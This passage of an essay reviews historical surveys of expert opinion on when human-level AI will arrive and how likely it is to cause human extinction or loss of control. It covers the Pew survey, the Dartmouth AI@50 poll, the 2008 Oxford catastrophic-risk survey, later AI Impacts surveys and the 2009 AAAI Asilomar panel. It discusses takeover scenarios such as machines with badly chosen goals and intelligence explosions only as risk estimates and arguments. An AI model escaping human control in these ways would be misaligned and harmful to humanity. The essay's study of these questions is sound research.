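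His answer was probably partly a joke, but it is close to Vinge's warning. Anderson and Rainie put it among the quotations at the front of their report. Elon University also used it in its news release, along with a warning that the quotations did not represent majority views. Journalists who read only the report's opening pages could have thought the answer was more typical than it was.

Very few of the other published answers come close to describing superintelligent AI. One anonymous respondent expected technology to be "developing itself" by 2020, perhaps faster than people could manage, which sounds like the start of an intelligence explosion. But the same person thought the systems would still have plugs. They predicted data disasters, the collapse of a major banking system and some badly drafted laws, after which people would sort out the problems at great cost. Another respondent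 thought machines would make more machines for profit until humanity lost control of what they were producing.

Pew's researchers knew about the stronger version of the worry, and their commentary on the scenario explains the Singularity and mentions Vinge, Kurzweil, Moravec, Bostrom and the Singularity Institute. They report that few respondents brought it up, and that most of those who did expected it long after 2020, if ever. Two of the respondents who used the term or cited Kurzweil's book were fairly relaxed. Barry Chudakov, a consultant, thought we were probably headed for the Singularity but called technology beyond our control "an alarmist construct". Jeffrey Branzburg, an educational consultant, accepted Kurzweil's view that technological progress is accelerating and trusted people to resist anything that gained too much power over them.

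### High concern or low concern

Agreement of 42% arguably reflects a lot of concern, because the scenario was extreme. About 310 well-informed people agreed that within fifteen years people would do themselves irreversible harm by losing control of their own technology. Some of those who disagreed objected only to the deadline. One anonymous respondent expected the problem about a decade after 2020, and another thought 2050 more likely. If Pew had asked whether people would ever lose control of an important technology, a majority might well have agreed.

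But some people who agreed were accepting a much weaker claim. One agreed if the statement meant "that there will be one or more significant 'accidents'". Others agreed but denied that the harm would be irreversible, which was the most frightening part of the scenario. Their explanations made these people hard to distinguish from the milder critics who disagreed.

The comments support the first reading for automation in general. Many technologists in 2006 were uneasy about handing decisions to computers, and they could give examples. The second reading is much better for superintelligent AI. Pew did not ask the 742 respondents whether they were worried about it, so we can't work out what share were, but 42% is far too high an estimate. Respondents who wrote about intelligent machines taking over usually dismissed the idea or put it off to a later generation, and people like Saffo were rare.

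The survey also asked respondents to rank four ways to spend money on information technology, which was a crude test of what they wanted done. Only 20% put an international security watchdog first or second, so at least half of those who agreed with the scenario must have ranked it lower or skipped the question. Most respondents preferred to extend the network and teach people to use it. This doesn't show that they were indifferent to losing control, since the watchdog was meant for security in general and none of the choices was to keep automated systems under human control.

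In *Predicting the Internet*, Vogels, Rainie and Anderson (2020) looked back at eight forecasts from this survey and three later ones. They recalled asking whether humans could control the development of technology, but the scenario about autonomous systems was not among the eight. It would have been hard to score, because respondents who agreed with it while thinking of surveillance and those who disagreed while thinking of the *Terminator* films could both claim to have been right.

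## The Dartmouth anniversary poll of 2006 and what AI researchers expected

Pew's respondents knew more about networks than about AI. Three months after the survey closed, many of the people who knew AI best met at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire for AI@50, an anniversary conference held from 13 to 15 July 2006. John McCarthy, then a young mathematician at Dartmouth, had gathered a small group there in the summer of 1956 to work on what he had named "artificial intelligence", and researchers usually date the field from that meeting. Five of the original group came to the anniversary: McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Oliver Selfridge, Ray Solomonoff and Trenchard More. The US Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, gave $200,000, according to The Dartmouth's *AI conference returns to College after 50 yrs*, and sponsored several dozen graduate students and postdocs.

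The organisers gave the audience wireless voting devices and asked them 39 multiple-choice questions over the three days. In one result that became well known, 41% said machines would take more than fifty years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% said they never would. So about four-fifths of an audience of AI researchers apparently thought human-level AI was either impossible or too distant for most of them to live to see.

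### Who voted and what they voted on

The organisers did not publish the results, and AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey* (2014) described the poll as informal, with an unknown number of voters. Müller and Bostrom obtained the figures from the organisers and printed three of the questions. On the best-known question, 123 people voted: 6 for within 10 years, 3 for 11 to 25 years, 14 for 26 to 50 years, 50 for "more than 50 years", and 50 for "never".

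It is less clear how many of the voters were experts. Müller, who was there, recalls an audience of many prominent researchers, the DARPA-funded students and a few theoreticians. Muehlhauser thinks many respondents were probably students. Several dozen students could easily have cast a third of the votes, and the published figures don't separate students' votes from researchers'.

The wording is a bigger problem. The question asked for the earliest date at which machines could "simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence", which echoes McCarthy's original grant proposal. Some voters may have taken "every other aspect" to include consciousness. The organisers were thinking about this too. *It's a no-brainer* (Bradbury, 2006) reports that Brock Brower, a member of the steering committee, told the Independent that IBM's chess computer Deep Blue "doesn't have a mental state",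 and wondered whether emotions were part of intelligence.

Two other questions from the same day suggest that the wording mattered a lot. When the organisers asked how soon people would understand the brain's architecture well enough to create a machine simulation of human thought, only 15 of 110 voters (14%) said never, and 46% said within fifty years. When they asked the same about the brain's basic mental steps, 21% of 89 voters said never. The famous question had only 13 more voters than the architecture question but drew 50 "never" votes, so many of those 50 people must have been objecting to the word "every".

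A superintelligence would not have to simulate every aspect of a person. A machine could be better than anyone at designing weapons and running companies without having a sense of humor. So someone could consistently answer "never" in the Dartmouth poll and still expect a machine like that within her lifetime.

### What the speakers said

The five veterans disagreed about the next fifty years. McCarthy thought human-level AI was likely by 2056 but not assured. He told Bradbury he had hoped the 1956 meeting would make "a substantial dent" in the problem, and that it hadn't because AI was much harder than anyone had anticipated. Selfridge expected computers to have feelings by 2056, but not to reach human level. Solomonoff thought really smart machines were not far off, while More doubted that machines would ever match human imagination. Kurzweil, who also spoke, repeated his forecast that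 a machine would pass the Turing test, by passing as human in conversation, within about 25 years. Many in the audience disagreed with him.

Solomonoff expected smart machines soon, and his worry about them was political and had little to do with losing control. He thought computers and similar technologies put a great deal of power into the hands of individuals and governments who might misuse it. He told The Dartmouth that he often thought about a dark side of technology that could make weapons easier to produce. He hoped that people would manage these dangers and that AI would help cure cancer and AIDS. More said he hoped machines would always be under human domination, which was closer to the fear of superintelligence. The sociologist Sherry Turkle thought that people's vulnerabilities in dealing with very sophisticated machines might matter more than what the machines could do.

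There were more than forty presentations, so somebody may have discussed loss of control without a reporter writing it down. If so, it didn't make much of an impression. Bradbury's article is mainly about why nobody has a robot butler. It mentions murderous machines only at the end, in a list of fictional AIs, including HAL 9000 and Skynet, meant to show how far real AI has fallen short of fiction.

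### Asking the enthusiasts

A small minority of researchers wanted to work on human-level AI directly. They called it artificial general intelligence, or AGI, to distinguish it from programs that do one kind of job. Ben Goertzel, one of the best known of them, worked with Seth Baum and Ted Goertzel to survey participants at the AGI-09 conference in Washington in March 2009. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) reports that 21 people took part. Eleven were academics, six of them PhD students, and most of the others worked for companies or independent research groups. All but four were doing AI research.

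Participants in the AGI-09 survey answered on paper and not anonymously, giving a best guess and a range of dates for each of several milestones. The median participant gave a Turing test pass a 10% chance by 2020, a 50% chance by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2075, according to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*. The median 50% dates were 2030 for passing a third-grade school exam and 2045 for doing research worthy of a Nobel prize. Some participants thought Nobel-level research would be easier than the Turing test, because a machine would have to fake boredom, irrationality and other human failings to pass as human.

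Bruce Klein's 2007 web poll had far more respondents, but less is known about them. Klein worked for the AI company Novamente and the Singularity Institute, so his "friends" had probably heard more about superintelligence than most people.

| Poll | Who answered | Number | What they put a date on | Median answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI@50, 2006 | AI researchers, students, a few theoreticians | 123 | Machines simulate every aspect of human intelligence | More than 50 years away |
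| Klein, 2007 | "Friends" of a futurist | 888 | AI surpasses human-level intelligence | Between 2030 and 2050 |
| AGI-09, 2009 | People at a conference on human-level AI | 21 | AI passes a Turing test | 2040 |

Only the AGI-09 survey is known to have included a question about harm. Its 21 participants estimated the chance of a strongly negative outcome for humanity if the first machine to pass the Turing test was built by an open-source project, the US military or a private company. Their answers varied widely, and four put the chance above 60% in all three cases. Several worried most about the machine itself, while others worried more about how its owners would use it.

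Only four people thought human-level AI would probably turn out badly, but the result is striking because the people at this gathering wanted it to exist. At least some of the four must have been helping to build it, unless they all happened to be the ones who did no AI research. Goertzel and colleagues thought that hope of a very good outcome, with wealth, health and early retirement for everyone, motivated much of the research.

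### How much the sample changes the date

AI Impacts warns that the AGI-09 participants were probably highly selected for optimism, since people who think human-level AI is impossible are unlikely to attend a conference on building it. The table therefore may not show a simple split between ordinary AI researchers, who expected human-level AI late in the century or never, and enthusiasts, who expected it around 2040.

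If all three polls had asked the same question, we could pool their answers, but the result would depend mostly on Klein's poll because it was so much larger. At Dartmouth, 23 of 123 voters, or 19%, expected the event within fifty years. Adding the 21 people from AGI-09, and assuming that all of them agreed, raises the figure to 31% and leaves the median at more than fifty years. Adding Klein's 888 friends, about half of whom gave dates before 2050, raises it to roughly 47% and moves the median to near the middle of the century.

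But the polls did not ask the same question, and this may explain more of the gap than the difference in samples does. When Müller and Bostrom asked several groups the same question in 2012 and 2013, the people from the AGI conferences gave a median date of 2040, and the Greek AI researchers and the most-cited authors both gave 2050, only ten years later. Only seven of the 170 respondents (4%) said that human-level AI would never have an even chance of existing, compared with the 41% who had said "never" at Dartmouth.

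Some sceptics may have been missing from the later survey. Dreyfus, the veteran critic of AI, refused to fill in the questionnaire and called it "a waste of time". A sceptic at Dartmouth was already in the room and only had to press a button on a voting device. Müller and Bostrom checked for this bias by pressing 28 people who had not replied to do so. They got three more answers, which showed no sign that non-respondents expected later dates, but three answers are too few to be sure. AI had also made progress in the six years between the two polls.

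In 2006, most researchers outside the AGI community probably did not expect a full imitation of the human mind within fifty years. The poll is much weaker evidence of when they expected machines that could do most human work.

### From "far off" to "no need to worry"

Many people in the 2000s believed that human-level AI was far away and concluded that nobody needed to worry about it. This is sometimes good reasoning. A town that expects the sea to reach it in sixty years, and can build a wall in five, may sensibly wait, because its engineers will have better materials later and the money can do more good elsewhere in the meantime. But the town needs to be fairly sure of the date, and it needs either to know how long the wall will take or to be able to see the water coming.

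The case for waiting was strong in one respect, because nobody in 2006 knew what kind of machine they would have to make safe. Speakers at Dartmouth were still arguing about whether AI should rest on logic or on probability. They also disagreed about how useful neural networks would be. One talk described the more powerful networks that Simon Osindero was developing with Geoffrey Hinton, work that helped start the deep learning boom. A researcher who spent that year designing safeguards for logical reasoning programs might well have wasted her time.

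The date was much less certain. Nine of the Dartmouth voters thought full simulation possible within 25 years, and even the most pessimistic participants at AGI-09 gave at least a 10% chance that machines would reach some of the milestones within a few decades. A researcher might have a best guess of 2080 for human-level AI but allow a 10% chance of it by 2035. If she also thinks there is a one in ten chance that it would end in permanent disaster, she is accepting a 1% chance of that disaster within about thirty years. That is quite high for a danger of this size, and her best guess of 2080 is not a good reason to dismiss it.

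Nobody knew how long the preparation would take either, or whether there would be a warning. A researcher who planned to wait for better evidence was in effect siding with Hanson against Yudkowsky.

A late date also doesn't answer Bostrom's and Omohundro's arguments, because they are about what a very capable machine with badly chosen goals would do, whenever it was built. "Never" would answer them completely if it meant that no machine could ever outthink people, but the question at Dartmouth was about something else.

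None of this shows that the people who voted for "more than 50 years" reasoned badly. The published results include their estimate of the date but not their opinion on whether anyone should worry.

### What students read

Peter Norvig, who spoke at AI@50 about using the vast amount of data on the web, had written the field's standard textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, with Stuart Russell of Berkeley. The last chapter of the first edition, published in 1995, ends with a section headed "What if we do succeed?", and the 2003 and 2009 editions kept it under almost the same heading.

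Russell and Norvig borrowed the question from *Small World*, a comic novel by David Lodge in which the hero asks a panel of quarrelling literary theorists what would follow if they were right. None of them seems to have thought about it. Russell and Norvig remarked that asking AI researchers what would happen if they succeeded could cause similar confusion. They were joking, but they knew the field very well, and their remark suggests that researchers were somewhere between unaware and dismissive, having heard of the goal and the danger but never thought them through.

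The 2003 edition has a longer discussion and lists the end of the human race among the possible consequences of AI, after lost jobs, lost privacy and other more ordinary troubles. It quotes Good on the ultraintelligent machine and mentions Vinge. Russell and Norvig were fairly calm about it. They thought robots would probably serve people rather than conquer them if designers built them to adopt their owners' goals, and they noted that the rapid growth of other technologies had always levelled off. In the final chapter, however, they wrote that human-level AI could threaten human autonomy, freedom and even survival.

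By 2009 the standard textbook had added Yudkowsky's Friendly AI and Omohundro's chess program, with more attention to how hard it is to specify the right goals. These ideas had circulated mainly among transhumanists, and the textbook included them within about a year of their publication in 2008. A student who read any edition in full would have met the question, but the later editions have more than a thousand pages, and many courses presumably finished before reaching the end of the book.

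### How the dates have moved

Since 2016, AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who publish in leading AI conferences and journals. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the latest survey, conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026. The researchers estimated when there would be an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. The Hungarian business site Portfolio reports in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) that their combined answer was 2061 in 2016, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in the latest survey. The expected wait fell from 45 years to 18 in eight years. The biggest change came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the period in which ChatGPT was released.

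This series is much better evidence of a change of mind than a comparison with Dartmouth, because the question stayed the same. But AI Impacts wrote to nearly 20,000 addresses, and only about 10% of the recipients replied. Researchers at the leading AI companies are also probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less.

Among the latest respondents, 72% wanted more research on AI safety, so they do not seem to have been reassured by a wait of eighteen years. They disagreed about speed, with 34% preferring faster progress over the next five years and 34% preferring slower.

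Wording also matters as much as it did in 2006. When AI Impacts asked when machines could take over every occupation, the even-chance date was 2098, 56 years later than the date for every task. The two questions sound nearly the same, and Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the survey are not sure why the answers differ so much. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that the date for all occupations was 2116 in the 2023 survey, so both dates are moving closer. But changing the wording still shifts the answer by far more than eight years of progress in AI have.

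## The Oxford catastrophic-risk survey of 2008

In July 2008, people surveyed at a conference in Oxford gave a median estimate of 5% for the chance that superintelligent AI would wipe out humanity before 2100. Most people who polled opinion on human-level AI in the 2000s asked only when it would arrive.

### Who came and what they answered

Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, a research group in Oxford University's philosophy faculty, held the Global Catastrophic Risk Conference from 17 to 20 July. The Future of Humanity Institute (2008) called the subject a "neglected area" in its registration notice. The speakers included astronomers, a flu expert, specialists in nuclear weapons and a speaker on insurance, as well as Hanson and Hughes. Only one of about twenty talks had AI in its title. Yudkowsky gave it on the last morning, and a book that the organisers launched at the opening reception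 included his chapter on the same subject. Oxford Martin School's *Conference* (2008), a short summary of the event, lists supernovae and the insurance industry among the topics, but not AI.

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, describe an informal questionnaire that went round among the participants. It asked for their best guess at the chance of various disasters before 2100, at up to three levels of severity. The medians were:

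| Cause of death | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All wars, including civil wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Biggest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Biggest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
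| All nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% |
| Any cause | not asked | not asked | 19% |

Sandberg and Bostrom plotted the individual answers as grey dots but did not state how many people replied. The number matters because in a group of fifteen, one or two different answers could noticeably move the median.

### All or nothing

Superintelligent AI ranked second from the bottom as a cause of a million deaths but joint top as a cause of extinction. It is the only risk in the table with the same median estimate for a billion deaths as for extinction. The extinction estimate is half the billion-death estimate for nanotechnology weapons, a fifth for an engineered pandemic, a tenth for nuclear war and a hundredth for a natural pandemic.

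The respondents seem to have thought that a superintelligence that killed a billion people would go on to kill everyone. That fits Bostrom's argument about machines with badly chosen goals. A virus runs out of people to infect and armies run out of missiles, but a machine that is turning the Earth into paperclip factories has no reason to stop at a billion deaths. The respondents did allow for smaller disasters, since their median estimate for a million deaths was twice as high as for a billion.

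The equal medians don't prove that each respondent thought the two outcomes equally likely. Suppose three people give chances of 5%, 5% and 20% for a billion deaths, and 1%, 5% and 10% for extinction. Both medians are 5%, though only the second person gives both outcomes the same chance. People also like round numbers, and few would bother to write 5% in one box and 4% in the next.

Another difficulty is that Sandberg and Bostrom did not ask how likely superintelligence was to exist by 2100, so people whose views had very different policy implications could give the same answer. Someone who thought it had a 10% chance of arriving by then, and a 50% chance of killing everyone if it did, would have written 5%. So would someone who was certain it would arrive and 95% confident that it would not kill everyone.

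### Why the medians do not add up

The eight extinction figures add up to about 17.6%, close to the 19% for all causes. The closeness is partly luck, so it doesn't show that the respondents were consistent and left a percentage point or two for other risks such as asteroids.

Some of the categories overlap. "All wars" includes nuclear wars, so adding those two rows together counts nuclear war twice. A war fought with nanotechnology weapons would also belong in two rows, and so would an engineered pandemic if an army released it. Oddly, the median for extinction by nanotechnology weapons is higher than the median for extinction by all wars. Some respondents may have been thinking of terrorists or lone madmen, as Joy had, or they may not have noticed the overlap.

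Even without any overlap, medians from different questions can't be added to get the total risk. If three people each give a different disaster a 30% chance and the other two no chance, the median for every disaster is zero and so is the sum, although each person puts the total risk at 30%. The sum can also be too high. If each person gives 10% to two of the three disasters, and each picks a different pair, every median is 10% and the medians add up to 30%, but nobody's total is more than 20%.

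For the same reason, to find how much of the total risk respondents attributed to AI, we would have to calculate the share for each respondent and then take the median. We can't get it by dividing 5% by 19%, which gives about a quarter. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) used the per-respondent method with a panel of AI experts, for catastrophes that kill more than a tenth of humanity. The median expert attributes about two-thirds of the risk this century to AI if AI progresses rapidly up to 2030, and roughly 30% if progress is slow.

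### What may have distorted the answers

Sandberg and Bostrom advised readers to take the results "with a grain of salt". They excluded blank answers, though some people may have left a box blank because they thought the chance was zero. If forty people had answered the question about AI and twenty had left it blank to mean zero, counting the blanks as zeros would have lowered the median to about the tenth-lowest of the forty answers.

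"Global Catastrophic Risks Survey" also mentions unpacking bias, the tendency to think an event more likely when somebody spells out the ways it could happen. Participants had to estimate the chance of death by superintelligent AI because it was on the form, even if they had never considered it before. The availability heuristic, judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind, may have had a similar effect on people attending a four-day conference on global catastrophic risks.

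The selection of respondents is probably a more serious problem. People who travel to a conference on global catastrophes presumably worry about them more than most. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives a recent example of how large this effect can be. Before an event at Harvard, the audience gave a median estimate of around 50% for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power. AI researchers had given a median of 5% to a very similar question in 2023. The two groups also differed in other ways, and AI had advanced for more than two years between the surveys, but self-selection probably explains a good part of the gap.

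The Oxford conference covered every kind of catastrophe, so its participants were less likely to have come because they feared AI. Judging by the programme, most were not AI researchers. They had no professional reason to defend AI but no special knowledge of it either, and many were probably relying on what Bostrom and Yudkowsky had told them.

Respondents also suggested what policymakers should do. Several wanted nuclear disarmament, or at least smaller arsenals that were harder to launch by accident, and the group showed much interest in defences against the misuse of biotechnology. They disagreed about AI and nanotechnology. Some wanted to avoid funding such technologies, while others wanted crash programmes to get them into the right hands and use them against other dangers. The median respondent thought AI five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction, but the group had much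 clearer ideas about how to deal with nuclear war.

### What AI researchers have said since

AI researchers answered comparable questions in several surveys from 2016 onwards. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* and *Forecasting AI Progress* cover the first two surveys in the table below, and AI Impacts ran the two later ones.

| Year | Who answered | Outcome | Deadline or assumption | Median |
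|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Oxford conference participants | Superintelligent AI kills everyone | By 2100 | 5% |
| 2016 | Machine-learning researchers | "Extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)" | Human-level AI arrives | 5% |
| 2019 | Machine-learning researchers | The same | The same | 2% |
| 2023 | AI researchers | Extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | None | 5% |
| 2024 | AI researchers | The same | None | 10% |

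*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that the 2016 respondents thought human-level AI was more likely to turn out well than badly. The 2019 figure in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) comes from 296 researchers who had presented at two leading conferences.

The median doubled between 2023 and 2024, but this exaggerates the change. Portfolio reports that 51% of the 2024 respondents gave a chance of at least 10%, counting all three versions of the question, so the median only just reached 10%. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, the share was between 38% and 51%, depending on the wording. When so many people choose either 5% or 10%, a few changed answers can move the median from one to the other. The average answer to the main version rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. The average is much higher than the median because a minority are very worried, with about a quarter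 of the 2024 respondents giving at least 25%.

The 2023 results also show something very like unpacking bias. AI Impacts asked some researchers how likely any future advances in AI were to cause human extinction or disempowerment, and asked others how likely human inability to control advanced AI was to cause the same outcome. The second can't be more likely, because it is one way for the first to happen, yet its median was 10%, against 5% for the broader question. AI Impacts assigned the versions at random, so no individual gave contradictory answers, but the extra detail seems to have made the disaster easier to believe.

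### Complaints about the questions

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association of AI researchers, declined to take part after reading the 2023 survey questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said that many of them took the "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective" and that some required respondents to assume machines would one day outdo people at every task. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam regretted taking part because the questions did not specify how AI would cause extinction. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face suspected that busy senior people ignored the invitation, as she had. Others pointed out that AI Impacts had received money from funders who also paid for campaigns about AI's existential risks.

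Dietterich's point about assumptions is right for the "extremely bad" question but not for the one about extinction or disempowerment, which mentions only "future AI advances". Van Erven's complaint applies equally to the Oxford questionnaire, whose only description of the danger was "superintelligent AI".

AI Impacts' *FAQ* has a good answer to the suspicion that worried people dominated the sample. The invitation to the 2023 survey described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. Respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median as everyone else, 5%. But "very little" included people who couldn't remember thinking about the subject at all. Their 5% is the same kind of answer that Ruth, the software engineer, gave the telephone pollster, but expressed as a percentage.

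Such numbers may depend heavily on how the question is asked. In a separate experiment, researchers showed people examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of death by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". The participants' estimates of the chance of extinction were nearly a million times lower than those of people who had given a percentage. AI Impacts replies that nobody has repeated this result, and that a person who meant a tiny chance would more naturally write 0% or 1% than 5%. That is reasonable, but the Oxford respondents also gave percentages, and they might have given much lower numbers in a different format.

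Many respondents to the later surveys may also have been thinking of something other than literal extinction, as AI Impacts concedes. The Oxford survey is clearer because it counted only deaths. Saffo's future, in which machines keep people as pets, would count as disempowerment in the later surveys but would not count in the Oxford one.

People can also think extinction fairly likely without making it their main worry. Portfolio mentions another survey, of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their chief concern in a free-response question. In the 2024 AI Impacts survey, 83% thought that AI's help in spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, while 46% thought the same of powerful AI with badly chosen goals.

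### The same number from different people

The 5% figures from 2008, 2016 and 2023 don't show that opinion held steady, because different people were answering different questions. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel answered a question closer to one of Oxford's. Its median expert put the chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within some five-year period before 2100 at 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. A tenth of humanity is now over 800 million people, close to the billion in the Oxford survey, for which the median was 5%. The Oxford figure is between the panel's two estimates, and the Oxford respondents did not know how fast progress would be.

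This suggests that the Oxford participants were not far more alarmed than experts are today. Their estimate may still be wrong, and there is no record of past superintelligences to check any of these numbers against. The comparison also doesn't show what AI researchers believed in 2008. Even if researchers change their minds slowly, we can't reliably infer those beliefs from the 2016 survey, because its median respondent had been in the field for only six years. About half of the respondents had therefore started their careers after the Oxford conference.

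## The AAAI panel on long-term AI futures, 2008-2009

The AAAI panel is better evidence of what leading AI researchers thought in 2008. That year Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research, the president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), asked some of the best-known people in the field to consider where their work might lead. One of their tasks was to respond to the fear that people would lose control of intelligent machines. As a group they thought this unlikely, and they advised telling the public so.

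### The panel and its instructions

AAAI lists twenty-five panel members, including Horvitz and his co-chair, Bart Selman of Cornell University. Other members were Sebastian Thrun, who had led the team whose car won the desert race in 2005; Andrew Ng, who later became a leading figure in deep learning; and Margaret Boden, a British philosopher who had written about AI for decades. The list does not include Yudkowsky, Bostrom or Omohundro, who had made the most detailed arguments that superintelligent AI was a danger.

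The panel's written instructions mention Good's intelligence explosion, Vinge's Singularity, and films about robots that escape control. Members were to address both the "myths and potential realities" of people's anxieties, and to consider whether the field needed research guidelines or policies to constrain what machines could do.

Members worked in three groups. David McAllester, who headed a computer science institute in Chicago, led the group on the pace of progress and the control of machines. Milind Tambe's group had to consider what disruptive advances might come and when, and David Waltz's group covered ethical and legal questions. They talked by email and telephone for several months. On 21 and 22 February 2009, nineteen of the twenty-five members met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, according to AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures*.

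Asilomar is famous among scientists for a 1975 meeting where molecular biologists discussed the risks of recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genes from different organisms. The biologists had recently halted some of their own experiments. Horvitz and Selman (2009) wrote in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* that they chose Asilomar mainly because it was "simply a fabulous place" to reflect, but also because they admired the biologists' sense of responsibility and hoped to write an equally clear report.

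They stressed that the two cases were otherwise different. The biologists had faced an urgent problem, while AI had made "relatively graceful, ongoing progress" at a pace that AI researchers openly called somewhat disappointing.

### The findings on pace and control

Horvitz and Selman published an interim report of a few pages in August 2009. They wrote that the panel was sceptical overall about an intelligence explosion, a coming Singularity and "the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems". They did not say how many members were sceptical of each, or how unlikely the members thought each was.

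They gave no dates either, although Tambe's group was supposed to consider timing. The report gives that group's subject as "shorter-term challenges". Members had discussed dates, however. According to the blog post *Artificial intelligence update 28* (2009), New Scientist reported that some of them thought human-level AI might take 20 years and others 1,000. Members with either estimate could doubt that an intelligence explosion would follow, but they could hardly have agreed on how soon to prepare for one.

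McAllester's group suggested reaching out to people and organisations about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes". They wanted researchers to share the reasons for their "overall comfort", explain how AI could improve people's lives, and turn attention to problems people could act on now.

Some panelists also wanted more research to define "intelligence explosion" better and to distinguish different ways in which machines might speed up their own improvement. Horvitz and Selman thought this would help people understand how likely such events were and what risks they carried. This recommendation is somewhat at odds with the advice to reassure the public. If researchers still had to define an intelligence explosion before they could estimate its likelihood, it was early to announce that the likelihood was low. The two recommendations may have come from different members. People can also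 be fairly confident that something won't happen without defining it exactly, but they don't usually recommend technical research on it.

Panelists agreed more widely that researchers should develop ways to understand and verify what complex computer systems might do, to "minimize unexpected outcomes". Their reasons for recommending this safety work had little to do with superintelligence. Yudkowsky would have wanted something similar, but he would have doubted that ordinary methods of checking software could cope with a machine that rewrote itself.

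The report is weakest on the beliefs of people who were worried about AI. Horvitz and Selman described a range of popular views, from Kurzweil's utopia to a "rise of intelligent machines", and attributed the fear largely to novels and films. They did not mention Bostrom's paperclip factory or Omohundro's chess robot, although both arguments were in print by then and neither requires machines to rebel. The panel may well have discussed these arguments at Asilomar, but readers of the report would not learn of any case for the danger other than the speed of an intelligence explosion, or what the panel thought was wrong with the other arguments.

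### Malicious use and other nearer worries

The panel worried more about criminals and hostile governments. Horvitz and Selman described future viruses and worms that could learn about a person over a long period, reason about what they had found, and then secretly cause damage. Horvitz and Selman knew of no such attacks, but the panel thought it wise to invest in security, cryptography and ways to detect intruders "in advance of evidence of such criminal efforts".

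This was good advice, and it shows that the panel did not think people should wait for a disaster before preparing for it. So the lack of any example can't have been the whole reason it was calm about loss of control. Members could easily imagine how the computer viruses of 2009 might lead to cleverer ones, since criminals were already writing software, but nobody could describe the steps from a program that schedules deliveries to one that takes over the world.

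Tambe's group also wanted machines that could explain their reasoning and uncertainty to users and hand over control to a person smoothly. It recommended using AI to protect privacy. Waltz's group asked who would be legally responsible if a machine that advised on medical treatment or chose targets for weapons caused harm that nobody had foreseen. It also discussed machines that seem to care about people but have no feelings, and suggested bringing in psychologists and lawyers.

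These problems arise when people trust limited machines too much or use them badly, and they are much like the ones that had bothered Pew's respondents three years earlier. A specialist in 2009 could work on them for an entire career without having an opinion about superintelligence.

### A public that seemed worried

Some panelists thought that non-experts felt a sense of urgency, and that attention, expectation and concern were growing in the general population, which counts against the claim that nobody cared. Horvitz and Selman listed "a growing interest and focus among non-experts on radical outcomes of AI research" among the reasons for the study.

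AAAI had no obvious reason to invent public anxiety, and the leaders of a profession don't usually plan a campaign to reassure people who aren't worried. But the panel was reporting impressions. It cited no poll, and its only example was Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* and a forthcoming film of the same name, which were mostly optimistic. AI researchers also meet an unusual sample of the public, because strangers who approach them at parties want to talk about robots. Brooks had made the same complaint about reporters in 2000. Horvitz later helped to study newspaper coverage of AI more systematically.

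Horvitz told the New York Times that "something new has taken place in the past five to eight years", according to Slashdot's *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009), a discussion of the newspaper's article. He added that "technologists are replacing religion" and that their ideas recalled the Rapture, the comparison Rees had made in 2003. Five to eight years before 2009 was 2001 to 2004, so Horvitz believed that interest was already growing when people were supposedly unaware of the idea.

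### "Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man"

Horvitz, Selman and six other members presented the panel's work in July 2009 at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence in Pasadena. According to IJCAI's *AAAI Study on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009), they had one hour. The speakers included Tambe and Waltz but not McAllester, who had led the group on control.

Ten days later, John Markoff, who had reported on Joy's essay in 2000, wrote about the panel in the New York Times under the headline "Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man". The article appeared online on 25 July and on the front page the next day. It began by describing computer scientists who were "impressed and alarmed" by advances in AI and were debating whether to limit research that might lead to loss of control.

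The interim report, which came out the month after Markoff's article, gave nearly the opposite impression. The panel had been asked to consider guidelines for research, so the debate Markoff described was probably real, but Horvitz and Selman proposed no limits. They had planned to tell the public that radical outcomes were unlikely, but their first big chance to do so led to a front-page headline about scientists who feared being outsmarted by machines.

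The theoretical computer scientist Lance Fortnow thought the article read "a bit like a bad science fiction story". In his blog post *The Singularity* (2009), he noted that the panel included many reasonable people, some of whom he knew well. One was McAllester, who told him that the first milestone would be people conversing easily with computers, which they would notice when automated help lines became helpful. The second would be an "AI chain reaction", McAllester's name for an intelligence explosion. McAllester would not name a date, but he said the Singularity could come within a couple of decades and would definitely come eventually.

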